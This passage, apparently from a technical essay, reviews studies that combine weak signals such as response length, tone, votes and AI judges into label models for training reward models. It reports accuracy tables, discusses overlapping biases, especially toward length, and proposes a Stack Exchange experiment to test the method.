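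Six functions applied to every dataset. They favored the response that was longer, harder to read, more repetitive in its vocabulary or more positive in tone, or that had more numbers or more phrases typical of preferred responses. Three more, for HH-RLHF only, favored the response with fewer offensive, harmful or vulgar words. The table gives each function's accuracy, with its coverage in parentheses:

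| Function | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, re-scored | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 52.4% (89%) | 57.0% (94%) | 67.4% (95%) | 70.0% (95%) |
| Reading difficulty | 52.7% (75%) | 55.3% (68%) | 57.8% (69%) | 60.5% (69%) |
| Word variety | 53.7% (51%) | 53.9% (52%) | 63.9% (53%) | 61.7% (62%) |
| Tone | 52.4% (84%) | 55.1% (65%) | 55.9% (65%) | 59.4% (70%) |
| Numbers | 53.3% (7%) | 61.4% (63%) | 71.7% (51%) | 63.5% (63%) |
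| Typical phrases | 54.4% (28%) | 57.5% (32%) | 60.8% (29%) | 58.5% (31%) |
| Offensive, harmful or vulgar words | 57–60% (1–4% each) | – | – | – |
| **Label model** | 53.2% | 57.4% | 66.0% | 67.8% |

On the last two datasets, length alone was more accurate than the label model that included it. The length function abstained on about 5% of pairs, but guessing at random on those would still give accuracies of 66.6% and 69.0%. The differences from the label model are within sampling error, so the other five functions probably added nothing on these datasets. On HH-RLHF and the original UltraFeedback, with abstentions treated the same way, the label model was about one point more accurate than length alone.

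The functions probably overlap too much for combining them to help. A longer response has more room for numbers and tends to repeat more words, so three of the functions often reflect the same difference in length. If a label model treats their errors as independent, it counts that difference three times.

The label model's confidence supports this explanation. Given the nine functions' measured accuracies, and assuming their errors were independent, a pair in HH-RLHF on which all nine agreed would warrant only 85% confidence. The label model gave more than 15,000 pairs a confidence of at least 98.5%. On the re-scored UltraFeedback, it gave 53% of new pairs a confidence of at least 95%. If those confidences were accurate, it would have been correct on at least 74% of all the new pairs, but it was correct on about 64%.

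The two versions of UltraFeedback also show how much a signal's accuracy depends on how the true preference is defined. GPT-4 rated the responses in both, yet length is 57% accurate in one and 67% in the other. Some of the difference may come from which responses each version pairs.

Hauptvogel and colleagues didn't test estimation without labels either. They compared preferred and rejected responses in the labeled part of each dataset to decide what each function should favor and when it should abstain. On UltraFeedback, they dropped the word-list functions because harmful words were more common in preferred responses, which a developer without labels would not have known.

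None of the functions checks facts. When a user asked for the year Nebraska joined the Union, the label model ranked the reply "What year?" above the correct answer, "1867".

### What the weak labels added to training

For the three larger datasets, Hauptvogel and colleagues kept between 1% and 10% of the original labels and replaced the rest with the label model's. They trained a small language model, DeBERTa V3, on the original labels alone, and then on mixtures with different numbers of weak labels, starting with the most confident. MT-Bench was too small to divide this way, so they generated about 24,000 new pairs with two small chat models and labeled those. The scores below are F1 on held-out original labels:

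| Dataset | Original labels | Original labels alone | Best mixture | All weak labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 52.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.1 | 56.0 | 51.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 51.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,838 | 64.3 | 64.7 | 58.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,419 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 58.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 968 | 58.1 | 60.8 | 58.8 |
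| UltraFeedback, re-scored | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| UltraFeedback, re-scored | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 65.3 |
| UltraFeedback, re-scored | 1,146 | 65.1 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 76.0 |

Adding all the weak labels made the reward model worse in nine of the eleven cases. Its score was then close to the label model's accuracy, at about 52 on HH-RLHF, 58 on UltraFeedback and 65 on the re-scored version. The reward model had mostly learned to imitate the label model. We would expect this when the errors are visible in the text, because such errors don't average out.

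Adding a few hundred to a few thousand of the most confident weak labels did help on both versions of UltraFeedback, mostly where original labels were scarce. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the best mixture in each row was chosen by its score on the test set. They are also small compared with the gains from more original labels. With 2,419 UltraFeedback labels, the best mixture added 2.0 points, while doubling the original labels added 2.9. The original labels come from a language model, so the extra ones would cost under $25 at Lambert's estimate of less than a cent each.

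The gain of 7 points on MT-Bench is the largest in the study, but it was measured on 386 test pairs. The standard error of the difference between two scores could be as high as 3 points, and 78.2 is the best score among 13 mixtures. The scores also rise and fall as the number of weak labels grows, from 72.0 with 1,152 to 77.3 with 1,902 and 71.7 with 4,372. The average gain over all 13 mixtures is 3 points. Every mixture beat the original labels alone, which is some evidence of a real benefit, but all 13 comparisons use the same baseline score, which may have been low by chance.

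The new MT-Bench pairs also contain new text, so some of the benefit may come from the text rather than the labels, as with WorldPM's first stage of training on votes. The study doesn't compare the label model's labels with a majority vote or with labels from length alone, so it can't show whether estimating accuracies helped.

### Popularity as a source

The film-ranking experiment by Shin and colleagues is closer to forum metadata, because three of its sources reflected popularity, including how many people had rated a film. Its results also show how the label model compares with single sources and with true rankings:

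| Training labels | Average distance from the true ranking (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| True rankings, 10% of the training set | 0.273 |
| True rankings, 25% | 0.247 |
| True rankings, all | 0.228 |
| Ratings from IMDb alone | 0.229 |
| Ratings from three sites, label model | 0.227 |
| The same three sites plus three popularity measures, label model | 0.244 |

Ratings from the three sites worked as well as a full set of true rankings, but the true rankings were based on ratings from a fourth site, and viewers answered nearly the same question on all four. A question-and-answer site has no equivalent set of sources, since votes and acceptance come from different people in different situations. Adding the popularity measures made the label model worse than IMDb alone.

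Shin and colleagues also ranked board games using only measures of popularity, such as how many people owned, wanted or had commented on a game. Training on 5,000 sets of games ranked this way worked about as well as training on 250 sets with true rankings. This is a fairly good result for free labels, but the true ranking came from the website's own formula, which may reward popularity. When the target was a game's average rating instead, training on popularity labels gave nearly twice the squared error of training on 144 true ratings. Part of that error may come from converting counts into ratings, which ranking doesn't require.

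The board-game model could also use the popularity counts as inputs, which a reward model can't do with votes.

### Programs, reward models and AI judges

Most recent work on weak supervision for preferences combines automatic judges. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) used GPT-4o to write 52 short programs that score a response on qualities such as structure, relevance and safety. They then combined the programs' outputs with Snorkel's label model. The result was 82.2% accurate on Prometheus, a preference dataset labeled by GPT-4. They report this as a 5.2% improvement over a majority vote. With only three programs, accuracy was about 59%.

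Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, improved the system by generating 80 programs and selecting fewer than 20 using 500 labeled pairs. They then trained reward models on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, using either the programs' labels or GPT-4's. On RewardBench, the models trained on the programs' labels scored 55.8% and 61.6%, compared with 52.2% and 57.5% for those trained on GPT-4's. The programs cost about $7 per dataset and GPT-4's labels about $300 to $360. But all four scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. On new pairs from the training datasets, the models trained on the programs' labels were 5 and 7 points worse, though this comparison favored GPT-4's labels because GPT-4 had also labeled the test pairs.

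Zhao and colleagues also applied an ordinary label model, which ignores shared biases, to the verdicts of their language-model judges:

| Task | Majority vote | Ordinary label model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 73.9% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Reddit preferences (SHP) | 62.6% | 61.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, better response | 70.1% | 57.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safer response | 69.8% | 57.0% |

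The effect of estimating the judges' accuracies ranged from a 10-point gain to a 13-point loss. We would expect such losses if some judges shared a bias and the label model treated their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Without true labels, a developer couldn't tell whether her task was more like the one in the third row or the fifth. One version of Zhao and colleagues' method reached 77.9% on the fifth task, so modeling the shared biases can recover the loss.

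The largest gains come from tasks with checkable answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, which picks the best of 100 answers to a question. Weaver uses 33 reward models and language-model judges, discards the least reliable, turns the remaining scores into yes-or-no votes and fits a label model that assumes independent errors. Averaged over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, it chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for taking the most common answer and 69.1% for averaging the scores of ten leading reward models.

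Weaver's advantage over simple averaging was smaller, between 2.4 and 10.1 points, when both used the same pool of judges and reward models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional judge or reward model helped less, because they tended to make the same mistakes on hard questions. Weaver still needs some labels, since it uses the answers to 1% of the questions to estimate how often the generated answers are correct.

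Using different kinds of evidence may reduce such shared mistakes. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) looks for errors in tests of systems that turn questions into database queries. Some of its labeling functions compare query results, some compare query structure, and others check the queries against the wording of the question. Functions of different kinds had an average correlation of only 0.08. On 298 hand-checked items, SALUS had an F1 of 91.9, compared with 89.0 for a majority vote of four language models. It also learns how reliable each model is on each kind of query, so the label model may not account for the whole gain.

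Automatic judges have advantages over metadata as sources for a label model. A developer can run them on any pair, including pairs of new responses, and can add more judges or discard bad ones. Metadata provides only four signals, two of which may be barely better than chance. But votes and acceptance record human choices, so judges and metadata could complement each other.

### The missing experiment

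We found no study that fits a label model to votes, acceptance, length and recency together, though one may exist. Research on question-and-answer sites usually treats acceptance as the truth. *An empirical assessment of best-answer prediction models in technical Q&A sites* (2019), for example, describes models that predict the accepted answer from features including votes, length and time of posting. Because quick answers are more likely to be accepted, it ranks the fastest answer first, which is the opposite of the recency function.

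A suitable experiment would start from public Stack Exchange records. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides separate collections of Stack Overflow answers with votes, acceptance and bounties (points that users offer for a good answer). The experiment needs several signals on the same pair of answers, so it could use these collections only where they overlap.

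*An Induced Multi-Relational Framework for Answer Selection in Community Question Answer Platforms* (2019) leaves votes out of its models because a vote total doesn't show whether the votes came before or after acceptance. Dev and colleagues' study of early votes used the order in which votes arrived, so a researcher with similar records could count only the votes cast before the asker accepted an answer. If the acceptance function also abstains on answers posted after acceptance, acceptance and recency will rarely label the same pair, but the label model could still estimate each from its agreement with votes and length.

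Annotators who know the subject would compare the answers without seeing scores, dates or authors' names. About 1,000 labels on random pairs would measure each signal's accuracy, and a separate set would serve as the final test. The researcher would then train the same reward model on the same pairs with labels from the label model and from each of these alternatives:

| Alternative labels | Purpose of the comparison |
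|---|---|
| Votes alone | To find out whether the other signals add anything |
| Length alone | To find out whether the label model has mainly learned to prefer length |
| Majority vote of the four signals | To find out whether estimating accuracies helps |
| A classifier that predicts the annotators' choices from the four signals, fitted on the 1,000 labels | To find out whether a small labeling budget works better than estimation without labels |

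The classifier could use the actual vote ratio and time gap, which the label model never receives. Another useful comparison is a reward model trained directly on the 1,000 hand labels, with no metadata. The researcher should choose all thresholds and dataset sizes before looking at the test set, and repeat each training run several times. The test should include chatbot replies as well as forum answers, since developers will use the reward model on chatbot text.

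The test set would have to be large if the gain is as small as the theory predicts. In the running example, the label model and votes disagree on 22% of pairs, and the label model is right on about 52% of those. The researcher would need about 3,500 correct labels on the disputed pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage, or about 7,800 labels if each annotator is 84% accurate. Annotators could skip the other 78% of pairs because the two methods give them the same label. At Lambert's prices, 7,800 labels would cost between $7,800 and $78,000.

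Several results would count against the method. If the label model's estimate of the accuracy of votes fell well outside the range implied by the hand labels, the independence assumption would have failed. If the combined labels trained a reward model no better than votes alone did, the estimates would have no practical value even if they were correct. The overall score could also rise while the score fell on pairs where the annotators prefer the shorter answer, which would mean that the label model had worsened the bias toward length. If the classifier performed best, a developer would do better buying 1,000 labels than estimating the accuracies without them.
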